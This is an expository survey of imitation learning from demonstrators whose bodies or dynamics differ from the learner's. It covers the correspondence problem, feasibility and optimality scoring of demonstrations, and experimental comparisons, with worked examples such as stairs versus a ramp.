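# Learning from Demonstrators Whose Bodies or Capabilities Differ from the Learner's

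## Demonstrations, dynamics and the two directions of mismatch

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, often a robot, learns a skill from recordings of another agent that already has it. The recordings are called demonstrations. Whoever produced them (a person, another robot, a piece of software) is the demonstrator, and the agent that learns from them is the learner. Engineers like this approach because showing a robot what to do is often easier than the alternatives. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a programmer who wants a robot to optimize something must first express it as a formula. This is hard, and a robot that optimizes a badly written formula can behave in ways nobody wanted. Trial and error may be expensive or unsafe.

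Standard methods assume that the demonstrator and the learner have the same body, or bodies similar enough that the learner can do whatever the demonstrator did. This is often false, as when a person teaches a robot arm, or when a laboratory buys a new arm and wants to reuse recordings from the old one. A demonstration can then be misleading in two opposite ways. It may show something that the learner cannot do, or it may show something that the demonstrator did only because its own body allowed nothing better. In the second case, a learner that copies the demonstration faithfully takes on a limitation that its own body does not have.

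### States, actions and three ways to imitate

The usual mathematical model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent is in a state *s* and picks an action *a*, the world moves to a next state *s′*, and the agent receives a numerical reward. States and actions can be almost anything. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) counts both motor torques and high-level task decisions as actions, and both camera pixels and joint angles as states.

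The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Dynamics depend on the body as well as the surroundings, since the same push on the accelerator moves a truck and a motorcycle very differently. The model's remaining parts are a distribution over starting states, ρ₀, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which weights a reward *t* steps in the future by γᵗ.

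A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. An imitation learner typically receives trajectories but no rewards, and it can learn from them in three main ways.

Behavior cloning treats learning from demonstrations as supervised learning, with states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as labels. Training makes those actions likely under the policy, usually by minimizing the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs. When the learner then runs the policy, a small error can take it to a state that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. This problem is called covariate shift.

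Adversarial imitation trains a discriminator and the learner's policy against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability *c* that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. The policy improves by trial and error on the reward log *c* − log(1 − *c*), which is high when the discriminator classifies the learner's behavior as the demonstrator's. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) shows why this works. With a perfect discriminator, the reward equals the logarithm of the ratio between how often the demonstrator visits a pair and how often the learner does. Maximizing the reward therefore brings the learner's frequencies closer to the demonstrator's.

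Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behavior, then computes a policy that does well by that reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate how this differs from cloning with the example of a car crossing a city. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the demonstrator never reached. Inverse reinforcement learning might learn a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, which applies on any street. However, many rewards fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Practical methods therefore need an additional principle for choosing among the candidates.

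*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes asking how the demonstrator solves a task from asking why it behaves as it does. It also notes that imitation learning does not generally aim to outperform the demonstrator, a point that is often misunderstood. Matching the demonstrator is a modest and sensible goal when the demonstrator is good and has the same body as the learner, but it is less obvious what matching would mean when their bodies differ.

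### What counts as doing the same thing

Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, who study imitation in animals and machines, have worked since 1998 on the correspondence problem, the problem of deciding which actions, states or effects of one body count as "the same" as those of a different body. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, they show that the answer is open even between two humans. If the person facing you raises her left arm, you could copy her by raising your left arm, or your right one as a mirror would. If she picks up a brush, copying her could require that same brush or just any brush. The choices become more abstract across species. Dolphins that imitate human trainers relate the trainers' waving forearms to their own pectoral fins, and the trainers' legs to their own tails.

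Their formal version uses two lists. Φ holds pairs of corresponding states, and Ψ holds pairs of corresponding action sequences. Corresponding action sequences that start from corresponding states must end in corresponding states, so if (x, y) is in Φ and (u, v) is in Ψ, the state that *u* leads to from *x* must correspond to the state that *v* leads to from *y*. Because Ψ pairs sequences, one of the demonstrator's actions can match several of the learner's. The imitator then tries to make its behavior as similar as possible to the demonstrator's, and the measure of failure is a sum of dissimilarities over *k* subgoals.

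The choice of dissimilarity measure and *k* matters a great deal. With k = 1, only the end result counts, so a knight can imitate a queen's zigzag across a chessboard by finishing on the same square, even though it cannot slide through the squares between.

The lists may not match one to one. Specifying a hand's position and orientation in space takes six numbers, so an arm with seven joints can usually hold its hand in one pose with many different joint settings. An arm with three joints can't match most of those poses. The mapping is therefore many-to-one in some places and has no match in others.

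Researchers can work around part of this. In *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn simulated two-dimensional arms with different numbers of joints and ignored some joints of the longer arm. If it had twice as many joints, they compared every second one. They also compared the trails of paint left by the arms' tips, which didn't require matching joints.

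Comparing effects in this way leaves the body out of the comparison, but someone must still choose which effects to match. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues tracked three blocks that a person moved around a table, but not the person's arm. If the learner's blocks start in different places, the learner can move a block the same distance in the same direction, bring it to the same final spot, or reproduce the three blocks' positions relative to one another. It generally cannot do all of these at once.

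Sometimes no choice of measure helps. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes a seven-joint arm that puts a book into the free part of a shelf. Some of its demonstrations pass over the books already there, and a three-joint arm can follow those. Others swing around the stack, and a three-joint arm that follows them as closely as it can may crash into the books. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021) makes the more general criticism that earlier methods needed a correspondence between demonstrations and learner, which may not exist.

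### The usual formal setting

Cao and colleagues therefore ask for less. They give the demonstrator and the learner an MDP each:

demonstrator: ⟨S, A_d, p_d, R, ρ₀, γ⟩

learner: ⟨S, A_l, p_l, R, ρ₀, γ⟩

The demonstrator and learner share the states S, the reward R, the starting distribution and the discount, but differ in their available actions A and dynamics p. The reward R(s, s′) depends only on the change of state, not on the action that produced it.

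Cao and colleagues discard the demonstrator's actions because the learner can't use them in this setting. An arm with three joints can't execute "turn joint six by ten degrees", and even when two bodies have the same list of actions, the same action can lead to different states. The learner therefore gets a state-only demonstration, a sequence of states without actions, and has to find its own way from each state to the next. A step from *s* to *s′* is feasible for the learner if at least one of its actions has a positive probability of producing it, and a trajectory is feasible if every step is. Feasibility is rarely so clear-cut in real recordings, so many methods compute a feasibility score instead of a yes or no.

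Comparing state changes can reveal differences that comparing states alone misses. In an example from Burnwal and colleagues, a demonstrator walks clockwise around a circle and the learner walks counterclockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so they match perfectly under a method that compares only the states visited.

The shared state space is a strong assumption. It is reasonable for two robots that have positions measurable in the same coordinates, but not for a robot watching video of a human, where somebody first has to translate one set of states into the other. Burnwal and colleagues class that as a difference of morphology rather than of dynamics alone. Differences of dynamics are more common than they sound, because even two robots of the same make can differ if one has a fading battery, a mechanical fault, a heavier load or a more slippery floor.

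In a small example, a short flight of stairs and a ramp lead up to the same door. The stairs take 3 actions and the ramp takes 7. Each action has a reward of −1, with no discounting, so the returns are −3 and −7. A legged robot can use either route, but a wheeled robot can use only the ramp. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, the three climbing actions correspond to the seven rolling actions if reaching the door is the only subgoal. If every stair is a subgoal, the climbing actions have no rolling counterpart.

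A shared reward R(s, s′) cannot represent effort, pain or wear that differs between bodies, because it assigns the same penalty to a stair whichever body climbs it. Suppose that climbing strains the legged robot's motors so badly that each stair should carry a penalty of 3. Its best route is then the ramp, with a total penalty of 7 against 9 for the stairs. A designer can recover some of these effects by adding a variable such as battery charge to the state, so that losing charge becomes a state change with a penalty. This works for quantities that both bodies have and that the recording shows, but it does little for the pain in a human demonstrator's knee.

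Other work does not make this assumption. *CrossTracer* (2026), a navigation system for several kinds of robot, gives each body its own map of how hard the visible ground is to cross, with different values for stairs, grass, curbs or narrow passages.

### Too hard for the learner, or too easy

When the legged robot demonstrates and the wheeled robot learns, the demonstration takes the stairs, and the learner cannot climb even the first one. A learner that picks whichever action brings it closest to the demonstrated next state will drive up to the bottom stair and stay there. The wheeled robot can still learn from the recording that the door is worth reaching, but the movement itself is useless to it.

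If the robots swap roles, the wheeled robot demonstrates the ramp, and the legged robot can copy every step exactly. The copied path is 4 steps too long for the legged robot, scoring −7 when −3 was available. By any measure of similarity the imitation is a complete success, and the learner has no reward signal with which to detect the shortfall.

Adversarial imitation makes things worse. If the legged robot tries the stairs, the discriminator can easily tell that route from the demonstrated one, so the better behavior earns the lower reward. Inverse reinforcement learning can make a similar mistake. If the method assumes that the demonstrator could have climbed the stairs, a cost of 1 per step cannot explain why it took the ramp. The stairs must then cost at least 7 in total, or more than 2.3 each. With these costs, the legged robot learns to avoid stairs, even though the demonstrator avoided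 them only because it could not climb. Preventing this error requires some account of the demonstrator's choice set, meaning all the behaviors it could have shown.

Cao and Sadigh give a similar example of cars that must reach a goal quickly without hitting an obstacle. One car can turn freely, one can turn only by right angles, and one cannot turn at all. They share the same reward, but each has a different best route. The free-turning car could copy the right-angle car's route but would lose time, while the right-angle car could not copy the free-turning car's route. The quality of a demonstration therefore depends partly on which car is learning from it.

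Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *VAMOS*, tested a situation very close to the stairs-and-ramp scene on two real robots, the four-legged Spot and the wheeled Hound, with a staircase and a ramp side by side. Both robots used the same route planner, trained on recordings pooled from several robots. On its own, the planner chose the stairs in 4 of 10 runs and the ramp in 6 for each robot. Spot reached the goal in all 10 runs and Hound in only 6. The researchers then gave each robot its own model, trained in simulation, of the ground it could cross. With these models, Hound took the ramp in 9 of 10 runs and reached the goal in 9, while Spot took the stairs in 8.

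The experiment had only ten runs per condition, and the team had first tuned the planner on hand-drawn paths through the same scene so that it would produce both routes. It still illustrates the infeasible case very well. It provides little evidence about the needlessly long case, because a run counted as a success if the robot arrived, so a Spot that took a pointless detour would also have scored 100%.

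Most of the robotics work described so far addresses demonstrations that are too hard for the learner. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which the learner can do more than the "constrained demonstrators" of its subtitle. Both problems can occur together. A person's hand is far more dexterous than a simple gripper but weaker and slower than many industrial arms, so a single recording may contain movements the robot cannot make and pauses it does not need.

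### What held the demonstrator back

"Less capable" covers several different things. Imagine this time that a legged robot, which ought to be able to climb, demonstrates the ramp.

A robot may have a damaged leg, which is a physical limit just as having wheels is. Human demonstrators have physical limits too. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) is about assistive robots, whose elderly or disabled users often cannot show the behavior they want. Jonnavittula and Losey object that existing robots learn as if every user could provide any demonstration, and so mimic what the user did instead of learning what the user meant.

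The interface can also be the limit, as when the robot's leg can climb but the person steering it remotely has no command for climbing. This is common in practice because a joystick with two or three axes cannot move all the joints of an arm at once. The resulting jerky path reflects the joystick more than the person.

The operator may never have noticed the stairs, or may wrongly believe that the robot would fall, and both are limits of knowledge. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, treat lack of expertise as one reason people fail to demonstrate their true objectives, and argue that a robot should estimate how expert its teacher is. Limits of knowledge also include false beliefs about how the world responds and about what a partner can do. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) addresses false beliefs about a partner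 when people and robots work together.

Finally, the operator may know about both routes and the robot's legs but still choose badly because their planning is limited, either by looking only one step ahead or by never comparing the routes' lengths. *Getting to Know One Another* lists cognitive biases in planning among the reasons demonstrations fall short. It also lists two reasons that are not limits. Sensitivity to risk is closer to a preference, and in deliberate teaching the demonstrator departs from the best behavior to make a point clear.

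All of these causes produce the same recording, seven steps up a ramp, but they lead to different behavior in later demonstrations. A damaged leg will keep the robot off the stairs in every building. A missing command stops mattering once someone connects a better controller, and ignorance of the stairs ends once someone points them out. Bad planning tends to get worse as the task gets longer.

They also differ in what we can infer about the demonstrator's goals from the choice of the ramp. If a leg was damaged or a command was missing, the stairs were never an option, so taking the ramp is no evidence of disliking them. An operator who had never noticed the stairs did not reject them either. An operator who knew about the stairs but planned carelessly did pass over a real alternative, so the choice is weak evidence of what that operator wants.

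## Scoring a demonstration by having the learner try to follow it

A wheeled robot should ignore a recording of another robot climbing stairs, but it can't determine from the recording alone that the climb is beyond it. In 2021, Cao and Sadigh proposed testing this directly by putting the learner where the demonstration starts, usually in a simulator, having it follow the demonstrated states as well as it can, and measuring how far it strays. Later that year, Cao and colleagues kept this test but changed how the learner tries to follow the demonstration. Much of the later work on feasibility scores builds on or criticizes these two methods.

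### Replaying a demonstration

A program with a simulator could check whether each step is feasible by trying every action, but a robot whose actions are continuous motor torques has too many to try. Cao and Sadigh instead use an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and predicts the action that leads from one to the other.

Cao and Sadigh want a model that gives the right action for a feasible step and the closest available action for an infeasible one. If the model instead returned "no such action" for every infeasible step, as a perfect one would, the method would discard demonstrations that the learner can almost copy along with those it can't come close to copying. To train the model, they have the learner move at random in the simulator, record each state, action and next state, and train a neural network to predict the action from the two states. They don't use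 the demonstrations in this training.

The learner then replays each demonstration s₀, s₁, …, s_N as follows:

s′₀ = s₀

a′ₜ = f(s′ₜ₋₁, sₜ)

s′ₜ ~ p(· | s′ₜ₋₁, a′ₜ)

Here *f* is the inverse dynamics model, and the primes mark what the learner actually does. The model's first input is the learner's current state, not the demonstrated one, so a learner that has fallen behind keeps trying to catch up. This gives a second trajectory, which the learner can produce because it has just done so. The drift F is the average distance between the two trajectories' states at the same time step.

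Two thresholds turn the drift into a feasibility score:

w_f = 1 if F < d_min

w_f = (d_max − F) / (d_max − d_min) if F lies between the thresholds

w_f = 0 if F > d_max

Suppose a robot can move at most 1 meter per step along a corridor, its inverse dynamics model is perfect, and the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.5. A demonstration at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 causes no drift and scores 1. A faster one at 0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 leaves the robot behind by 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6 meters. The drift, averaged over the four states, is 0.3, so the score is 0.5. A demonstration at twice the robot's top speed has a drift of 1.5 and scores 0. If the demonstrator leaps to position 2 and waits there, the robot falls behind for one step and then catches up, which gives a drift of 0.25 and a score of 0.63.

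The thresholds are necessary because real models make mistakes. Errors compound here as they do in behavior cloning, so even a feasible demonstration shows some drift. Cao and Sadigh measure this drift by replaying the learner's own random trajectories, which are feasible by construction, and set d_min to the smallest value. The upper threshold is harder to choose. Setting it to the largest drift among the learner's own trajectories would exclude demonstrations that the learner can nearly copy, while setting it to the largest drift among the demonstrations could let in ones that the learner has no chance of following. Instead, they replay the learner's own trajectories while nudging its state by a small amount at every step, and set the upper threshold to the largest drift that results. The engineer picks the size of the nudge for each task. If it is too large, infeasible demonstrations get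 positive scores.

A low score may still mean that the learner cannot follow the demonstration, or it may mean that the model is bad at predicting actions for that kind of movement. Training the model on random motion makes the second cause quite likely. A two-legged robot that moves its joints at random tends to fall over before it has taken a step, so its model sees few of the state changes that make up a walk. The thresholds don't correct for this because they come from the same random motion. Cao and Sadigh suggest, mainly to save computation, that the learner could first imitate all the demonstrations without scoring them, then use the resulting rough policy to collect the model's training data. That policy's movements should be closer to the demonstrated ones.

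### A separate score for quality

Some demonstrations are poor regardless of the demonstrator's body. Cao and Sadigh therefore add an optimality score, which starts from the demonstration's return, η = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, sₜ₊₁). The reward depends only on changes of state, so returns can be compared across demonstrators with different bodies. The method assumes that the learner receives each demonstration's return but not the reward function, which is still more information than imitation learners usually have.

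Raw returns would be unfair to demonstrations with difficult starting points. A car that starts one step from its goal gets a higher return than a car that drives perfectly from the far side of the map. A learner that kept only the high returns would see mostly easy starts and never learn what to do from the difficult ones. Cao and Sadigh correct for this by comparing each demonstration with the best one that started nearby:

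b(s₀) = the highest return among demonstrations that start close to s₀ and have w_f > 0

w_o = exp( −(η − b(s₀))² / 2σ² )

The parameter σ sets how quickly the score falls as a demonstration drops below the benchmark *b*. Infeasible demonstrations don't count toward the benchmark, because they could set a standard the learner can't meet.

In the earlier example, robots can reach a door by stairs (return −3) or by a ramp (return −7). Suppose the data contain both routes and σ = 2. A wheeled learner cannot use the stairs, so the benchmark is −7 and the ramp scores 1. A legged learner can use both routes, so the benchmark is −3 and the ramp scores only e⁻², or about 0.14. The optimality score can therefore detect a needlessly long route, but only if someone has demonstrated a better one. If every demonstration uses the ramp, the benchmark is −7 for the legged learner too, and the ramp scores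 1.

The benchmark also relies on nearby starting points being about equally difficult. Cao and Sadigh point out that this fails when an obstacle separates two neighboring locations, because the routes from them may have very different lengths.

The final weight is the product w = w_f × w_o, so a demonstration needs to do reasonably well on both scores. Every step in a demonstration gets that demonstration's weight, and the learner draws steps for training with probability proportional to their weights. Crucial and trivial steps in the same demonstration therefore get equal weight, but Cao and Sadigh argue that this does little harm, because crucial steps recur across many highly weighted demonstrations and so come up often in training. Any imitation method that works from states alone can use the resulting sample.

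The experiments used 1,000 demonstrations per task. For the swimming, walking and arm tasks, 1% were good demonstrations by the learner's own body, 49.5% were half-trained attempts by that body, and 49.5% were good demonstrations by a different body. For a simulated swimmer with a disabled back joint, the average return was 20 with no scoring, 24 with the feasibility score alone, 63 with the optimality score alone and 122 with both. For a real robot arm with all but three of its joints fixed, the corresponding returns were −1,177, −1,203, −902 and −500.

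Scoring by feasibility alone achieved almost nothing in these two cases because the data included half-trained attempts by the learner's own body, which were feasible but bad. Even a flawless filter that removed every demonstration by the other body would have left a data set in which 98% of the demonstrations were bad. In a driving task, correcting for starting points raised a slow car's return from −4,812, with raw returns in place of the benchmark, to −654 with the full method.

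### Learning to follow by trial and error

Cao and colleagues wanted a feasibility score that did not depend on an inverse dynamics model. They give the learner a practice task, the feasibility MDP (f-MDP), whose only goal is to stay close to the demonstrated states. The learner trains on this task by reinforcement learning, trying actions and favoring those that bring more reward. The f-MDP keeps the learner's own states, actions and dynamics, and changes only the reward and the starting points.

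In the one-step version, the learner starts each attempt at a state drawn at random from all the demonstrated states and takes a single action. Its reward is minus the distance between the state it reaches and the next demonstrated state. After enough practice, the remaining distance shows how closely the learner can reproduce that step.

This method is flawed because it may start the learner from demonstrated states that the learner could never reach. If a simulator places a wheeled robot at the top of the stairs, the robot will roll the rest of the way to the door and match the demonstration perfectly, even though it could never have climbed the stairs.

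The trajectory version avoids this by starting only at the demonstrations' first states, which are open to the learner because all the agents share a starting distribution. An attempt then lasts as long as the demonstration, with this reward at each step:

R_f = −‖sₜ₊₁ − sᵈₜ₊₁‖

Here sᵈ is the demonstrated state and *s* is the learner's. The learner can earn a total reward of 0, the highest possible, if the demonstration is feasible; otherwise its total is below 0.

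This version also optimizes over a longer horizon than the earlier replay. The replay chooses each action to reduce the distance to the next demonstrated state, so a robot that cannot step over a low barrier might push against it indefinitely. Reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of the rewards, so it can find a detour around the barrier that increases the distance for a while and reduces it later.

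Once the learner has practiced, each demonstration ξ receives the weight

w(ξ) = exp( (−D − C) / σ ), with D = Σₜ γ_fᵗ ‖sₜ − sᵈₜ‖

D is the discounted distance between the learner's attempt and the demonstration. The parameter σ sets how tolerant the score is, and C shifts all the weights up or down together.

The discount factor γ_f is below 1 because once the learner leaves the demonstrated path, its later states are usually wrong too. Without a discount, almost any long infeasible demonstration would accumulate a very large distance, and the score could no longer separate demonstrations that are nearly feasible from those the learner cannot come close to following. For the same reason, Cao and colleagues score whole trajectories rather than individual steps, since a late step would score badly because of an early mistake. They used γ_f = 0.9 throughout and recommend a lower value for agents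 that move a long way at each step.

A discount of 0.9 makes the score depend mostly on the early steps. A distance at step 10 counts for about 35% of its full value, and one at step 50 for about 0.5%. If a demonstrator walks across a room for 60 steps and then climbs the stairs, a wheeled learner can follow the walk perfectly, and the demonstration will get a weight close to 1 even though the learner cannot complete it.

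### From distances to training data

Suppose three demonstrations of equal length have discounted distances of 0, 0.5 and 4, with σ = 1 and C = 0. The learner samples steps in proportion to their weights, as in the earlier method.

| Discounted distance | Weight | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1% |

Cao and colleagues sample steps by weight rather than multiplying each step's contribution to the training loss by its weight. They note that training usually uses small batches, and a batch of only low-weight steps would barely change the policy, so sampling by weight wastes fewer batches. Cao and Sadigh also sample by weight, because multiplying the loss by very large weights can make training numerically unstable.

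Because the learner samples steps, longer demonstrations supply more of the samples. If the worst demonstration in the table were ten times as long as the others, its share would rise from 1% to about 10%. Poor demonstrations also gain share when there are many of them. With 100 feasible demonstrations of weight 1 and 1,000 poor ones of weight 0.018, the poor ones supply about 15% of the samples, compared with 91% without weights.

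Cao and colleagues usually set C to the highest total reward of any demonstration. The best demonstration then always has a weight of 1, even if none of them is feasible. Suppose the learner follows three demonstrations badly, with distances of 4, 4.5 and 8. With C = 0, the weights are 0.018, 0.011 and 0.0003. With C set to the best total reward, which is −4, they become 1, 0.61 and 0.02, as in the table.

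The learner trains on the same shares of 62%, 37% and 1% whatever the value of C, because C multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights become shares. Checking whether the learner can follow any of the demonstrations requires looking at the raw distances. The older inverse dynamics score is more informative here, because its thresholds don't depend on which demonstration is best, so it can give every demonstration a zero.

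The weights can also guide data collection. Cao and colleagues average them for each demonstrator and request more demonstrations from those with high averages. In a test that started with one demonstration per body, this did better than asking every demonstrator equally often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How much the scores helped

Cao and colleagues tested their score on four simulated bodies standard in robotics research. Swimmer is a chain of three links, Walker2d has two legs, HalfCheetah has a front leg and a back leg, and Hopper has one leg. For each body, they altered one physical property to create a learner and four demonstrators.

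| Body | Altered property | Learner | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Joint limits (front, back) | 100°, 10° | 100°, 12°; 100°, 20°; 100°, 100°; 10°, 100° |
| Walker2d | Foot friction | 24.9 | 19.9; 9.9; 0.9; 0.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Joint force (front, back) | 1%, 100% | 5%, 100%; 50%, 100%; 100%, 50%; 100%, 5% |
| Hopper | Gravity | 15 | 20; 9.81; 5; 2 |

Useful demonstrations were scarce by design. The first two demonstrators in each row supplied 50 demonstrations each (25 for HalfCheetah), and the other two supplied 500 each. Cao and colleagues chose the mixtures so that imitating everything would fail, as otherwise there would be nothing for a score to fix. They ran each method five times, with these average returns:

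| Body | No score | Inverse dynamics score | f-MDP score | Weakest p-value for the f-MDP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 31 | 48 | 74 | 0.116 |
| Walker2d | 261 | 227 | 3,144 | below 0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,444 | 2,594 | 2,831 | 0.188 |
| Hopper | 3,010 | 1,916 | 3,330 | 0.026 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The last column gives the highest p-value from comparing the f-MDP score with each of the other methods. For Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the f-MDP score's gain over its closest competitor, the inverse dynamics score, was not significant. The same was true in a second Walker2d experiment, where the learner had low friction (p = 0.297). Five runs are too few to detect modest differences reliably, so the f-MDP score may well be better in these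 cases, but the data don't establish it.

The first Walker2d experiment is far more convincing. The f-MDP score raised the return about twelvefold, while the inverse dynamics score did slightly worse than no score on Walker2d and much worse on Hopper. An unreliable feasibility score can evidently hurt learning, presumably by discarding good demonstrations along with the bad.

Following every demonstration more closely did not help either. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019), which trains the learner to follow demonstrated state sequences as far as possible, did worse than unscored imitation on all four bodies. On Swimmer, Cao and colleagues also tried a method that translates states and actions from one body to another, but its return was only 5.

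The f-MDP score also worked well with a fifth of the original demonstrations, which left about ten from each of the two similar bodies. The return was 68 on Swimmer and 3,138 on Walker2d, close to the full-data results. The choice of distance measure had a larger effect. Summing absolute differences worked about as well as straight-line distance on Swimmer, but comparing only the angles between state vectors worked less well because it ignores the vectors' size.

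The robot arm experiment used the bookshelf task, with 5 demonstrations by the three-joint arm and 43 by the seven-joint arm. The evaluation subtracted 1 point per time step and 10,000 for hitting anything, and added 5,000 for getting the book into the free space. Over 100 trials on the real arm, the f-MDP score beat every other method on both return and success rate, with p-values below one in a million. This is strong evidence, but only for a single task in which many of the seven-joint arm's paths were highly unsuitable for the learner.

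For the simulated bodies, practice in the f-MDP added only about 500,000 steps to the 70 million used for the imitation that followed. On the arm, it added about 5,120 steps to 25,600. Cao and colleagues call this negligible, although it increases the number of steps by a fifth.

### Mixed styles and later refinements

The practice policy receives only the learner's current state, so nothing in its input identifies which demonstration to follow. If one demonstration passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a single policy cannot follow both from the same starting point, and a feasible demonstration may get a poor score. Cao and colleagues reduce this problem by training a separate practice policy for each demonstrator, but this requires knowing who made each demonstration and doesn't help when one demonstrator uses several routes.

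Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*, tested the inverse dynamics score and the f-MDP score on demonstrations from an unknown mixture of bodies. On new versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, both scores did worse than imitation without scoring. Qiu and colleagues attribute the inverse dynamics score's failure to the random motion used in training, and the f-MDP score's failure to the mixture of styles. They add that practice in the f-MDP is slow because the learner can't usefully work on a late step until it has mastered the earlier ones. Their own method groups demonstrations of similar style and scores each group with a discriminator. They designed the test to suit this method, but bias against the earlier scores seems unlikely, since Zhangjie Cao is an author of this paper and of the two that introduced those scores.

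More recent methods compute the score differently. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) predicts the action for each demonstrated step and where that action would take the robot, then compares the result with the next demonstrated position. Scoring each step separately prevents early errors from affecting later scores, but like the one-step f-MDP, it does not check whether the robot could have reached the point where the step begins. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) estimates feasibility from the robot's experience during training, without a dynamics model. *VISTA* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks on a large scale, training a robot model on 100,000 recordings from handheld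 grippers after screening them partly for how faithfully the target robot could execute them.

Even a perfect feasibility score does not lower the weight of a poor demonstration that the learner can follow. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to matter most when the demonstrator is more restricted than the learner. If a legged robot learns from one recording of the ramp and one of the stairs, it can follow both exactly, so both get a weight of 1. The ramp takes seven steps and the stairs take three, so 70% of the training samples come from the worse route. The earlier optimality score, with σ = 2, would cut the ramp's share to 24%, but only because the returns of both recordings are available and one recording shows the stairs.

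## Scoring a demonstration against the learner's own experience

The inverse dynamics score and the feasibility MDP (f-MDP) both have the learner follow each demonstration from its first state and measure how far it strays. Another family of scores instead measures how closely each demonstrated step, meaning a pair of successive states, resembles steps that the learner has produced itself. Whatever the learner has done is feasible for it, so a similar step in a demonstration probably is too. The lack of a similar step is much weaker evidence that a demonstrated step is infeasible, because the learner may just not have tried it yet.

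### Sorting demonstrations by style

Qiu and colleagues designed their score for demonstrations that mix several styles. In the nearly deterministic settings they study, a policy does roughly one thing in each state, so it cannot imitate demonstrators who pass an obstacle on different sides. They therefore first sort the demonstrations by style, without needing to know who produced each one.

This requires a measure of similarity that works for demonstrations of different lengths, so they train a neural network F that turns a sequence of states into a list of numbers. From each demonstration they draw two sub-trajectories, each consisting of 15 or 20 states taken at regular intervals. Training makes F's outputs similar for two sub-trajectories of the same demonstration and dissimilar for sub-trajectories of different ones, an approach known as contrastive learning. If *a* and *b* come from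 the same demonstration, their loss is

−log( exp⟨F(a), F(b)⟩ / (exp⟨F(a), F(b)⟩ + Σ_c exp⟨F(a), F(c)⟩) )

Here ⟨·,·⟩ is the cosine similarity, and *c* runs over the sub-trajectories of other demonstrations in the batch.

On its own, this loss would also push apart two demonstrations in the same style. A second term, (λ/2)‖F(a) − c_k‖², pulls each output toward the nearest of K cluster centers. Values of λ from 0.003 to 0.1 worked well, but above 1 nearly all outputs collapsed into one or two clusters. Too few clusters mix the styles and lower the returns, while extra clusters mostly add computing time. Qiu and colleagues used 5 or 10 clusters and warn that hundreds would take too much computation.

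### The discriminator as a score

Each cluster then gets its own adversarial learner, with a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator's output D estimates the probability that a step came from the policy rather than a demonstration. Qiu and colleagues use D as the step's score, so a demonstrated step scores well if it resembles the policy's own steps.

A perfect discriminator gives a step the score D = p_l / (p_l + p_d), where p_l and p_d are the step's frequencies in the learner's behavior and in the cluster's demonstrations. A step that the learner never makes scores 0, and one that it makes exactly as often as the demonstrators scores 1/2. The score therefore depends partly on what else is in the cluster. For example, if half of a cluster's steps come from staircase demonstrations and half from ramp demonstrations, a wheeled learner might imitate only the ramp demonstrations. Each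 ramp step is then twice as common in the learner's behavior as in the cluster and scores 2/3, while the staircase steps score 0. If the cluster contained only the ramp demonstrations, the same ramp steps would score 1/2.

Once these learners finish training, the scores are fixed. A new policy then learns to imitate all the demonstrations together, sampling steps in proportion to their scores.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with unscored imitation and the two earlier scores. On simulated bodies, they changed gravity for Hopper, foot friction for Walker2d and leg force for HalfCheetah. The ratios below show how many demonstrations came from each of four demonstrators, starting with the two most similar to the learner.

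| Body and mixture | No score | f-MDP | Inverse dynamics | Cluster discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1:1:1:1 | 2,926 | 2,947 | 1,547 | 3,259 |
| Hopper, 1:1:25:25 | 1,083 | 1,040 | 908 | 3,113 |
| Walker2d, 1:2:2:2 | 318 | 283 | 1,688 | 2,077 |
| Walker2d, 1:2:20:20 | 287 | 339 | 345 | 1,629 |
| HalfCheetah, 2:2:2:2 | 2,882 | 247 | 2,126 | 2,997 |
| HalfCheetah, 2:2:5:5 | 2,201 | 1,613 | −327 | 3,246 |

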